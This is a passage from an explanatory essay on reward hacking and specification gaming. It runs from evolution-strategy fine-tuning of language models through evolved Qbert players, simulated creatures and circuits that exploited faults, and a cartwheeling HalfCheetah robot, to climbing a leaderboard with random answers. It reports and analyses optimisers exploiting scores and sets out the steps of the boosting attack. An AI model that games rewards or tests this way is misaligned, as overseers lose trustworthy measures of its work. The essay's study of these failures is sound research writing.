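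The choice of model also helped EGGROLL. RWKV, the family used in these runs, is recurrent and keeps a fixed amount of memory per answer, whereas a standard transformer's memory grows with the length of the text. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL performed similarly to GRPO on Qwen transformers. For a 14-billion-weight RWKV model, GRPO needed more memory than the hardware had. EGGROLL raised that model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30% in 12 hours on 32 GPUs.

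Training from scratch shows how much these methods depend on pretraining. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model that uses only 8-bit integers, a design that is awkward to train with backpropagation. With more than a million perturbations per update, it reached 3.40 bits per byte on test text, against 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. Plain gradient descent is a weak baseline, since language models are normally trained with Adam. The integer model's training fitted on one GPU but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer's. With a population of two, which is close to MeZO, the result was far worse. Doing without derivatives was again a disadvantage, as one would expect where no earlier training has narrowed the problem.

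### Does perturbing weights lead to fewer exploits?

Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is inherently less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Their evidence is one experiment, in which they trained Qwen2.5 7B to give short answers. The reward was

−|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

with lengths in characters and nothing for being right. There were two training prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, so any single character earned full marks. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with "No" as the target. Qiu and colleagues then tested the models on eight other simple questions, such as the capital of France, with 20 answers to each, and trained every setting with four random seeds.

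The researchers counted a model as hacking the reward if it gave short answers made of nonsensical symbols. GRPO sometimes produced such models when it had little or no penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the original's. ES had no penalty and never produced nonsense. It also stayed closer to the original model. One ES setting scored 0.889 out of 1 with a divergence of 0.27, while GRPO without a penalty scored 0.867 with a divergence of 0.86, even after the researchers excluded the models that hacked.

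This is thin evidence for a general claim. ES had twelve runs, four at each of three settings, and even if one run in five ended in nonsense, all twelve would be clean 7% of the time. A slightly larger penalty also stopped GRPO from producing nonsense, and it then scored 0.911, though it drifted further. ES also had not optimized the score very hard. A score of zero means missing the target length by 2,000 characters, so ES's 0.889 means its answers missed by 222 characters on average, probably because a few were very long.

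Qiu and colleagues give two reasons why ES might hack less. First, reinforcement learning samples tokens at random, so it can find a meaningless symbol that gets a high reward and then make that symbol more likely. ES instead varies the weights, and each perturbed copy answers without randomness. Second, ES optimises the average score of many perturbed models rather than the score of a single one. Suppose an exploit scores 1 at one exact setting of the weights, but only 1% of the perturbed copies around that setting also score 1 and the rest score 0.2. The copies average about 0.21, so ES would favour an honest solution whose copies all score 0.8.

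That argument covers only fragile exploits. If a slightly perturbed model can still carry out the exploit, averaging offers no protection. Augmented random search also perturbs weights, yet it found the robot policies that collected the survival bonus by standing still. The protection also depends on how widely the perturbations are spread. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient at a single point if the perturbations shrink fast enough as models grow, which leaves hardly any averaging to penalise a fragile exploit. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence yet for their account of how ES smooths the reward.

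No independent group appears to have repeated the conciseness test. Qiu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. The forgetting that Abdi and colleagues observed is a reason to doubt this, since guardrails are also learned earlier and not measured by a task score.

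## Evolved game players, creatures and circuits that exploited faults

The robots that stood still to collect their survival bonus exploited a gap in the reward, in a simulator that worked as intended. A search can also raise its score by exploiting faults in the game, simulator or hardware that produces the score. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy from the 1970s to train networks to play eight Atari games, including Qbert. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, avoiding enemies, and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. One run found a previously unknown fault in the game that was worth almost a million points.

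### An evolution strategy from the 1970s

Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to know whether OpenAI's success with evolution strategies depended on that method's particular design, which estimates a gradient from all the perturbed copies. The older method, which they call canonical, just averages the best copies. One round goes as follows:

1. Make 798 copies of the current network, which has about 1.7 million weights, and add different random noise to each.
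2. Let each copy play one episode and record its points.
3. Sort the copies by score and keep the best 50.
4. Average the noise of those 50, counting the higher-ranked copies more, and add the result to the current weights.

In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

where εᵢ is the noise of the copy in place i and σ is the fixed size of the perturbations. The weight wᵢ is proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i), and the 50 weights add up to 1. The best copy therefore gets 8.2% of the total, the tenth 3.4% and the fiftieth 0.02%. As in OpenAI's method, only the ranking of the scores counts.

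The network receives the last four processed frames as small grey images and picks the joystick action with the highest output. An episode lasts up to 25,000 decisions and continues after the agent loses a life, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted the search to find strategies that span several lives. Each episode starts with up to 30 moves in which the agent does nothing, so the same network can face slightly different games.

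Each training run used 400 processors for 10 hours, and each method had three runs per game. The table gives each run's average score over 30 test episodes, with the best run first. The OpenAI column comes from a version that Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote with OpenAI's help.

| Game | OpenAI's method | Canonical method |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| Seaquest | 1,424; 1,040; 960 | 2,850; 1,203; 947 |
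| Enduro | 115; 80; 58 | 87; 77; 69 |

Across the eight games, the canonical method did significantly better in 9 of the 24 paired runs and significantly worse in 7. Qbert is the only game where the canonical method's best run beat the other method's best run by a factor of 20.

### Two faults in Qbert

The canonical search found two unusual ways to score in Qbert. In the first, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows, the agent gets the points for killing it, and the cycle starts again.

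Chrabaszcz and colleagues changed their explanation of this loop between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, they wrote that the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain another. In the published version, they wrote that the game, for an unknown reason, does not count the death as a lost life, and that this bug was already known. The behaviour on the screen is the same, but the agent is using the game's rules in the first explanation and a fault in the second.

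In the second, the agent completes the first level and then hops from platform to platform, seemingly at random. Instead of the game moving on to the second level, all the platforms start to blink and the agent gains points very quickly until the episode ends. Lehman and colleagues add that the game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. The previous best published score was around 24,000. Even the original developers of Qbert, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug. It also works on an original Atari console, so a mistake in the experiment's emulator did not cause it.

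The network did not trigger the fault reliably. According to the preprint, 22 of the 30 test episodes ended with a low score, which leaves eight that hit the fault. Eight episodes at 970,000 points and 22 at 6,000 would give almost exactly the published average of 263,242 and standard deviation of 433,050. The record-setting network therefore probably did worse in most episodes than the best network from OpenAI's method, which scored 12,775 every time.

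The selection rule may help explain why the fault stayed unreliable. Each copy plays only one episode per round. If 27% of the copies hit the fault, about 210 of them compete for 50 places, and one episode is not enough to tell a copy that would hit it every time from one that hit it by chance.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues present the result as a strength of evolution strategies, which on some games "learn to exploit the environment and perform much better". But the record score is a nearly worthless measure of skill at Qbert, because almost all of it comes from a level the agent had already finished.

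Some policies for other games are harder to classify. In Alien, the agent picks up an item that makes it invincible, then goes to where new enemies appear and collects points for eliminating them. This doesn't exploit a fault in the game, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that the search sometimes produced policies that pursued large rewards and neglected the main objective. They suggest this happened because they used the game's raw points, while reinforcement learning researchers sometimes cap each reward.

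### Stuck in Seaquest and Enduro

In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen, the same search did not learn to surface for air. Most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right, which occasionally hit an enemy, until the oxygen ran out. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent kept its car in the middle of the road and accelerated, bouncing back whenever it hit a rival.

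Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe both policies as local optima that are easy to reach. They need no complex behaviour and score far more than random play, so they are hard for the search to leave. To surface, the submarine must also stop shooting at enemies near the bottom, so a copy that rises at the wrong moment probably loses points and drops out of the best 50.

Small changes to a policy that could already finish the first level were enough to reach the million-point fault, so finding it does not show that the search was powerful in general. Even so, only one of the three runs found it, and none of the three runs of OpenAI's method did. A run that finds no fault is therefore weak evidence that a game has none. If each run has a one-in-three chance of finding a particular fault, all three runs will miss it about 30% of the time.

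### Creatures that gained energy from physics errors

Researchers ran into such faults long before they trained networks on Atari games. In 1994 Karl Sims, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, published a system that evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. The search changed both each creature's body shape and the network that moved its joints. It typically kept the best fifth of 300 creatures in each generation and replaced the rest with altered or combined copies of the survivors.

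The swimmers' score was their speed through simulated water. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator at first used *Euler's method*, the simplest way to compute motion. It moves each part in a straight line for a short time step, then recalculates the forces and repeats. This works well for ordinary movements, but errors build up when parts move fast.

A weight swinging on a frictionless spring shows how large the errors can get. Its energy should stay constant. With Euler's method, each step of length h multiplies the energy by

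1 + (2πfh)²

where f is the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once per second gains 4% in energy each second. One that swings ten times per second ends each second with about 51 times the energy it started with.

Some of the swimmers exploited this error by twitching small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims's published version of the simulator uses a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

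The creatures that Sims selected for jumping were scored on their height above the ground. They used a different fault, which was that the simulator mishandled some collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Other creatures moved by hitting themselves with their paddles, because the simulator did not conserve momentum correctly. Sims could see these faults in the animations. The video on his page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes outtakes that he says show "unexpected methods of cheating".

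Some exploits worked even when the simulated physics was correct. When Sims scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. The simulator computed the falls correctly, but falling was fast enough to score well. Sims solved the problem by letting each body collapse and come to rest before scoring began.

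A corrected score can still be exploited. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with another simulator, first scored jumping by the highest point that the creature's centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. When he looked at the creatures, he found large blocks balanced on a long thin pole. The pole kicked off slightly and the body toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air without a jump.

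In Krcah's second experiment, the scores looked like a breakthrough until he watched the behaviour. Unexpectedly good scores had also made Robert Feldt suspicious in 1997, when he was evolving a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low mechanical stress. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once. The controllers applied forces so large that the number exceeded what the computer could store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

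### Circuits that used more than their wiring

Two experiments with real electronics suggest that scoring candidates in the real world removes the faults of simulated physics, but that candidates can still exploit anything physical that affects the measurement.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and connections a computer can reconfigure. The search could set 1,800 bits, which determined the functions and wiring of a 10 by 10 block of cells. The circuit had no clock or other timing component. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish between tones whose cycles last at least 20,000 times as long.

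To score a candidate, a computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. At first, a circuit that just connected its input to its output earned a small score, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Thompson found that the search could not escape these useless circuits, so he recalibrated the score to give them zero.

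Each generation had 50 candidates, tested for five seconds each, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The output had no visible errors from about generation 4,100. To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson ran a second search that fixed cells at constant values one by one and kept each change only if performance did not drop. Thirty-two cells mattered. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

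Lehman and colleagues describe this case in stronger terms than Thompson's paper supports. They say the circuit worked only at the temperatures of the laboratory and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly across the roughly 10 °C range it had experienced during the search. At 23.5 °C and 43 °C, outside that range, it made errors a small fraction of the time. He did not try a second chip, but he moved the final population to another part of the same one. There, the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

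Whether this circuit is an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. Thompson deliberately left the search free to use all the physical behaviour of the silicon, and by that standard the circuit succeeded. A manufacturer who wanted a design for thousands of chips would have to treat its dependence on one region of one chip as a fault in the test.

In the second experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. A search controlled switches on a circuit board that set how a group of transistors was connected. It produced a circuit with an oscillating output, but according to *radio emerges from electronic soup* (2008), an account of the experiment, a closer look showed that the circuit was behaving like a radio receiver, picking up a signal from outside instead of generating one.

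The score measured the output signal but not its source. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) reports that only exhaustive testing revealed the receiver's antenna, a long track on the circuit board. Bird thought that one key mutation had probably enabled the circuit to pick up radio frequencies. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell found that even many of the circuits that worked as intended were hard to analyze afterward.

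The radio is an exploit if judged as an oscillator, because it would stop working without the outside signal. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, were also interested in it as a new kind of sensor. They compare its origin to that of the small bones in the mammalian ear, which were once part of the jaw. Most research on evolving sensors starts from a list of requirements, but this circuit evolved a sensor that no one had specified.

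### How far the anecdotes go

These cases are strong evidence that exploits happen. Sims has outtakes on video, Thompson published his measurements, and the Qbert bug works on a real console. Many of the accounts in Lehman and colleagues' collection come from the people who ran the experiments, because everyone whose anecdote was selected became a co-author of the paper. Thompson was not a co-author, which may be why his result became more dramatic in the retelling.

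The collection cannot show how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in the field for stories through mailing lists, received 90, and published 32 as "greatest hits". They did not count the searches that produced nothing strange. If all 90 stories had described exploits, the rate would be 9% across 1,000 experiments but 0.09% across 100,000. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them, but leave that for later work.

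The published record is also biased in the other direction, because scientific papers usually describe only the final, successful experiment and leave out exploits that the researchers found and fixed along the way. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers know the problem well but that it is absent from the academic literature. Judging from long experience rather than measurement, they believe that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for.

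Exploits that nobody noticed are missing from both kinds of record. Most known cases had a conspicuous sign, such as a creature flying through the air or an implausibly good score. An evolved controller that got 5% of its speed from an integration error would probably look normal. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly and to examine their own experimental design as an adversary would. Watching helps less with circuits, since the evolved radio's output looked like an oscillator's.

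### Adding noise so that unreliable faults stop paying

Researchers who evolved robot controllers often ran the search in a simulator and then moved the best controller to a real robot, where it would fail if it relied on a quirk of the simulator. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, a researcher at the University of Sussex, developed a method to prevent this. It randomly varied the simulator from trial to trial, especially the features that did not match reality, so that a controller relying on one of those features would work in some trials and fail in others.

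Suppose that an exploit earns E when the fault works, which happens with probability p, and F when it does not. An honest controller earns H every time. Over many trials, the exploit has the higher average only if

pE + (1 − p)F > H

Suppose the exploit scores E = 100 when the fault works and F = 10 when it doesn't, while the honest controller scores H = 60. The exploit then has the higher average only if the fault works in more than 56% of trials. If the noise makes it work in only 30%, the exploit averages 37, and the search will favour the honest controller. The designers don't need to know that the fault exists, as long as the noise disrupts it.

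Whether noise protects against a fault also depends on how many points the fault earns. In Qbert, the random waiting time at the start of each episode was a mild form of such noise, and the fault worked in only 27% of the test episodes. A success scored 970,000 points and a failure about 6,000, so the fault would have beaten the next-best run's average of 16,673 even if it had worked in just over 1% of episodes. Scoring each copy by the worst of five episodes would have been a better defence, because a network with a 27% success rate hits the fault five times in a row only about once in 700 attempts. But this takes five times as many evaluations.

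Randomising the right feature can remove an exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored almost all their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score well by eating every other object. Once the researchers randomised the order, that strategy stopped working.

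Thompson planned to use the same principle in hardware. He proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could not do well by relying on one chip. His results give this some support, because the circuit tolerated the temperature changes it was exposed to during the search but not larger ones. He cautioned that the approach might not work, since no test could cover every combination of conditions.

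Adding noise to a simulator does little to prevent the exploitation of a fault that works every time. Euler's method adds energy to the weight on a spring whatever the length of the time step. Halving the step to 0.5 milliseconds cuts the gain for the fast swing from 51-fold to about sevenfold per second, which is still a large reward for twitching. A simulator that varied its step at random would therefore still favour the twitching swimmers. The solution is to compute the motion more accurately.

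A search can also find candidates that behave randomly. Charles Ofria, who studied small self-copying programs, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. He then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but some programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and deleting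 any program that would have outpaced its ancestors there.

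## A hyperparameter search that broke a physics simulator

The searches that exploited Qbert and Sims's simulator chose network weights and body shapes directly. A search can also lead to exploits without choosing either. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the settings of an algorithm that teaches HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, to run. None of the settings described how the robot should move, but some of the tuned agents cartwheeled instead of running, and a few went so fast that the simulator failed.

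### A planner inside a learner inside a search

The algorithm was PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Kurtland Chua and others published in 2018. PETS is *model-based*, meaning that it learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the robot's next state from its current state and the forces on its joints, and uses those predictions to choose actions. The model is a group of neural networks, and PETS averages over their predictions to limit the effect of any one network's mistakes.

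HalfCheetah is a flat, two-dimensional robot with six motorised joints. Each episode, which Zhang and colleagues call a trial, lasts 1,000 timesteps. At every timestep, PETS plans as follows:

1. Draw several hundred sequences of future actions from a normal distribution.
2. Predict the total reward of each sequence with the learned model.
3. Keep the best tenth or so and move the distribution towards them.
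4. Repeat this several times, carry out the first action of the resulting plan, and plan again from the new state.

This procedure, the *cross-entropy method*, is itself a black-box search and a close relative of the evolution strategy that played Qbert. With the expert's settings, it scores 500 sequences in each of five rounds, or 2,500 for every action the robot takes. Each sequence covers 30 timesteps and six joints, so it consists of 180 numbers.

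After each trial, PETS adds the new experience to its data, retrains the model and starts the next trial. The outer search treats 300 such trials as a full training run and looks for the settings that make the run end well. It had eight settings to work with:

| Part of PETS | Setting | Range searched | Expert's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.04 | 0.001 |
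| Model training | Weight decay | 0.0000001 to 0.1 | 0.000075 |
| Model training | Training epochs per trial | 3 to 20 | 5 |
| Planner | Rounds of sampling | 3 to 8 | 5 |
| Planner | Sequences per round | 200 to 700 | 500 |
| Planner | Share of sequences kept | 4% to 50% | 10% |
| Planner | Smoothing between rounds | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Planner | Planning horizon, in timesteps | 5 to 60 | 30 |

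In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues tuned the three model settings and the five planner settings separately, leaving the other group at the expert's values. The objective was the average return (total reward) over the three most recent trials.

Scoring each candidate by how accurately its model predicted the robot's movements would have been a poor alternative, as a side experiment on HalfCheetah shows. The worst agents' models fitted their own latest trials better than the best agents' models did, because the worst agents kept falling over and their data contained little else. A search for the lowest prediction error could therefore have selected agents that left the robot lying on the ground.

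### Copying the best agents along with their settings

Random search drew 40 configurations and trained each for all 300 trials, 12,000 trials in total. Hyperband, which stops weak candidates early, had a budget of 11,982 trials. Both methods keep a candidate's settings fixed throughout training, although the best settings may change as training proceeds. Early on, for example, the model is inaccurate and its errors build up with each predicted step, so short plans may work better. Once the model improves, the agent can plan further ahead.

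*Population-based training* (PBT) changes the settings while the agents learn. Zhang and colleagues trained 40 agents side by side, each starting with random settings. After every five trials, PBT did the following:

1. Rank the agents by their recent returns.
2. Replace the worst eight with copies of agents from the best eight, including their learned models and settings.
3. Change the copied settings slightly in three-quarters of the copies, and draw new ones from the full ranges in the rest.

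In the original version of PBT, a slight change means multiplying each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, so a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012.

This is hill climbing with a population, except that each survivor is a partly trained agent as well as a list of settings. Zhang and colleagues also copied the agents' data, though the original description of PBT had left unclear whether to do so. If one agent found a high-reward way to move, its copies inherited the recorded experience of moving that way. Without this copying, the average score of the top five HalfCheetah agents fell by 25% when the search tuned the planner and by 75% when it tuned the model.

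Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant with backtracking. Reinforcement learning agents often lose performance suddenly, so this variant saves the best agents found so far in the search. It periodically replaces poor performers with these saved agents, restoring both their models and their settings.

### From stumbling to cartwheeling

Some of the tuned agents learned to make the robot cartwheel continually, which built up far more speed than running. When PBT tuned the model settings, the top five agents averaged about 50,000 points.

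In the current version of the task, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, the reward at each timestep is the robot's forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large forces. A return of 50,000 over 1,000 timesteps therefore means an average speed of about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. In the planner experiments, agents that kept running typically scored around 10,000, or about 10 metres per second.

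*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, a blog post by four members of the team (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), describes the failure. The agent stumbled, found that it could turn a fall into a cartwheel, and kept cartwheeling until MuJoCo could no longer compute the motion. The post includes a sample of the error log, which contains a warning of an infinite or huge acceleration about 40 seconds into an episode that would normally last 50.

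The cartwheel and the overflow are different faults. The reward increases with forward speed without limit, regardless of posture, and a fall doesn't end the episode. A robot that can travel faster by rolling would therefore get more reward by rolling even in a perfect simulator. The overflow is a numerical failure that stopped the agents' training, so it gained them no reward, unlike the fault in Qbert, which itself produced points. Zhang and colleagues ended a method's curve once a third of its agents had crashed from an overflow.

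The simulated physics may have become inaccurate before the overflow. In one caption, Zhang and colleagues blame a bug that lets the robot's speed rise to infinity, but in the main text they attribute the speed to the cartwheels. With the task's default physics step of 0.01 seconds, a robot moving at 50 metres per second travels half a metre between calculations of the contact forces. Errors at that speed may have added energy, as they did for Sims's twitching swimmers. Running the same agents with a shorter physics step would show how much of their speed depended on such errors, but the paper reports no such test.

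### How a learning rate can lead to a cartwheel

The settings affect how the robot moves by changing how well the agent predicts and plans. In the random and Hyperband searches over model settings, most configurations had returns close to zero, because a planner can't plan usefully with a bad model. A weak planner with a good model still achieved mediocre returns.

The planning horizon may matter especially for cartwheels. The search covered horizons of 5 to 60 timesteps, or 0.25 to 3 seconds at 0.05 seconds per timestep. Zhang and colleagues trained 40 agents that differed only in this setting. Those with short horizons did well for about ten trials but never learned the gaits with higher returns. A likely reason is that a quarter-second plan covers only the speed lost in a stumble, while a longer plan can also cover the speed gained by rolling.

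The reward already allowed the exploit, and the outer search found settings that made the agent capable enough to use it. An expert who tested the task only with the default settings might have concluded that the reward worked well.

### A tuning success and an exploit

Zhang and colleagues present the result mainly as a success. They report large improvements over human experts in their abstract, and in their introduction they describe an agent so successful that it "breaks down" the simulator. On their conference poster, they list breaking the simulation among the results.

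The blog post calls the cartwheel "non-intuitive, exploitative", but also takes it as evidence that existing algorithms had more potential than researchers had realised. Nathan Lambert and colleagues point out that MuJoCo scores had become a substitute for good real-world performance, which is what people actually want, and that this left the field open to gaming. They call for new simulators and tasks. Lambert was more direct in a later Interconnects essay, *OpenAI's o3*. He says that the robot "was supposed to learn to run" and uses the cartwheel as an example of *over-optimisation*, which happens when the optimiser is stronger than the environment or reward it learns from.

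Tuning made PETS much better at raising its score, but the highest scores came from a behaviour that nobody wanted from a running robot. This exploit makes the paper's largest gain hard to interpret. On HalfCheetah, the tuned agents scored about ten times as high as agents with the expert's settings. On Hopper, they scored 1.5 to 2 times as high. On Daisy, a simulated six-legged robot, the expert's settings did about as well as most of the tuned ones, although the main text says that automatic tuning always beats manual tuning. The tenfold gain therefore reflects HalfCheetah's unlimited reward more than how much tuning usually helps.

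The amount of data used for tuning also matters for an algorithm like PETS, because model-based learning is attractive mainly for needing little data. A search of 12,000 trials uses 40 times as much experience as the 300 trials of a single agent. That is feasible in a simulator but would be very difficult on a physical robot.

### Why backtracking kept the robot on its feet

When PBT tuned the planner settings without backtracking, a few agents learned to roll and scored far above the rest. With backtracking, the whole population reliably learned to run fast instead of rolling, and most agents finished with scores around 10,000.

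Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens before the first successful cartwheel. The agent has to fall first, which lowers its score. Backtracking responds to the drop by replacing the stumbling agent with an earlier one that ran well. Plain PBT also replaces agents, but only those in the bottom fifth, so some stumbling agents had time to turn their falls into a roll.

Rolling is like the higher hill in the first section's two-hill example, and the valley in front of it is a phase of falling over. Backtracking kept the population on the lower hill, which happened to be the one the designers wanted. It was meant to improve the search, not to prevent exploits, and judged by score alone it made the search worse. It could just as easily block a better running gait that starts with a clumsy phase. It also doesn't prevent exploits that raise the score from the beginning, such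 as standing still to collect a survival bonus.

The evidence that backtracking offers protection is also limited. Most of the random-search agents in the planner experiment also finished around 10,000 without any backtracking. When the searches tuned the model settings instead, the plot of their scores marks four points where the simulation broke. The plot compares four methods, one of which used backtracking, so backtracking may not have offered protection in that case.

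### Schedules that worked only once

PBT produces a *schedule*, a record of how each setting changed during training. To test whether the schedules were useful in themselves, Zhang and colleagues trained new agents with the best schedule or fixed configuration from each search, using five random seeds.

The schedules did not always carry over, even to new runs of the same task. On HalfCheetah, PBT had scored highest during the search, but in new runs the fixed settings from random search and Hyperband did better than the schedules from either population method. On Hopper, the schedules still did better. The fixed settings did not transfer from one robot to another, but they were more dependable than the schedules when training was repeated on the same robot.

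Zhang and colleagues suggest that the new agents' different starting conditions may be the cause. Another, simpler difference is that during the search, an agent could inherit a model and data from whichever agent was doing best, and PBT adjusted its settings in response to that agent's progress. A new agent received only the list of settings, so the schedule might lengthen its plans before its own model was accurate enough to support them.

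Picking the best schedule from a noisy search adds to the disappointment, because part of its higher score is luck. The same was true of some of the apparent gains on Karpathy's training script. Averaging the last three trials removes some of the variation between episodes, but it doesn't remove the effect of a lucky discovery early in training that influenced the rest of the run.

Numerical overflow also occurred in some of the new HalfCheetah runs, so the exploit probably did not depend on one lucky agent whose copies took over a population.

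Zhang and colleagues also tuned all eight settings together, with twice the budget. PBT again did best on Hopper, but random search and Hyperband both beat it on HalfCheetah. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PBT, as an evolutionary method, handles many settings poorly unless it has more computing time. But eight is not many, and CMA-ES, another evolutionary method, did well with 14 in the comparison on Karpathy's training script. The result may also be due to chance, because a few agents that discover rolling can determine which method's top five has the highest average.

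Hyperband's early cuts were also a problem, because settings that ranked well after 33 trials often ranked no better than average after 300. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the best settings change during training. But each comparison covered only 6 to 18 configurations, so many of the individual correlations between early and later rankings are too uncertain to show much.

### What has changed since

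The standard HalfCheetah task still rewards cartwheels. It is now on version 5 in Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, which the Farama Foundation maintains. The task's version history lists no change to how the reward treats speed or posture, and episodes still never end early. Episodes can end early for some of the other robots. The foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes a setting, for robots such as Ant, that defines the range of heights at which the robot counts as healthy.

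MuJoCo now automatically resets the simulation when it detects an instability, according to its documentation. In HalfCheetah, this could result in a large penalty for an overflow. If a robot has travelled 2,000 metres and the reset returns it to the start within one 0.05-second timestep, the reward formula gives it −40,000 for that step, unless the surrounding code catches the error first. The agent would then have a reason to stay just below the speed at which the simulation fails, but not to stop cartwheeling.

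A different benchmark had limited the reward before Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments. In DeepMind's Control Suite, which *dm_control* (2020) describes, a similar robot called Cheetah earns

r = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

per timestep, where v is its forward speed in metres per second. Ten metres per second earns the full point and 50 earns no more. The cap takes away the incentive to accelerate until the simulator fails. It doesn't require running, though, so a robot that cartwheels at 10 metres per second still gets a perfect score.

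The Control Suite's developers also looked for exploits in advance. They ran several learning agents on every task and revised the tasks until they judged the physics "stable and non-exploitable". They cite Sims' Law, a principle from Karl Sims's 1994 work, which holds that a search will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even rounding errors. But this kind of test reveals only the exploits that the test agents can find. HalfCheetah could have passed when PETS used the expert's settings and failed after PETS was tuned.

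No later group appears to have reported a hyperparameter search that broke a simulator in the same way, but recent work has found other weaknesses in these benchmarks. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) studied MBPO, a model-based method that trains its policy partly on experience generated by its own learned model. MBPO's results in OpenAI Gym gave it a reputation for learning from little data, but it often does worse than soft actor-critic in the Control Suite, which also runs on MuJoCo. They trace the problem to faults in the algorithm that they could correct. Researchers who tested MBPO only in Gym would have overestimated how widely its advantage applied, even though MBPO did not exploit anything.

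In *Learning to Run a Marathon*, Gábrisch and Megyeri trained Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid agents to move in one direction as fast as possible without losing their balance. Researchers usually train such agents for a fixed number of timesteps. They warn that this can limit the agents' performance in unexpected ways, a problem the paper's subtitle calls "overfitting to speed".

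## Searching against a fixed test set or leaderboard

HalfCheetah's cartwheels depended on a reward that ignored posture. A search can also find an exploit when the score measures the right thing and the software has no bugs. Any finite test set contains chance patterns, and a candidate that fits them scores higher than it would on new items.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends storing held-out test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis to keep the test fair. But researchers often score one model after another on the same items and let each score guide the next attempt, as Karpathy's autoresearch loop does with its validation data. Competitions have the same problem, so Kaggle, a company that hosts them, splits the hidden answers into two parts. It uses one part for the scores entrants see on a public leaderboard during the competition,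 and the other part, the private leaderboard, for the final ranking.

### Scoring 60% with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that an entrant can climb a public leaderboard without learning anything about the task. In their *boosting attack*, the entrant submits random answers to yes/no questions and uses the returned scores to combine them. A slightly stronger version goes as follows:

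1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Record each list's score.
3. Invert every list that scored below half, so that each yes becomes a no and each no a yes.
4. For each question, choose the answer that most of the lists now give.

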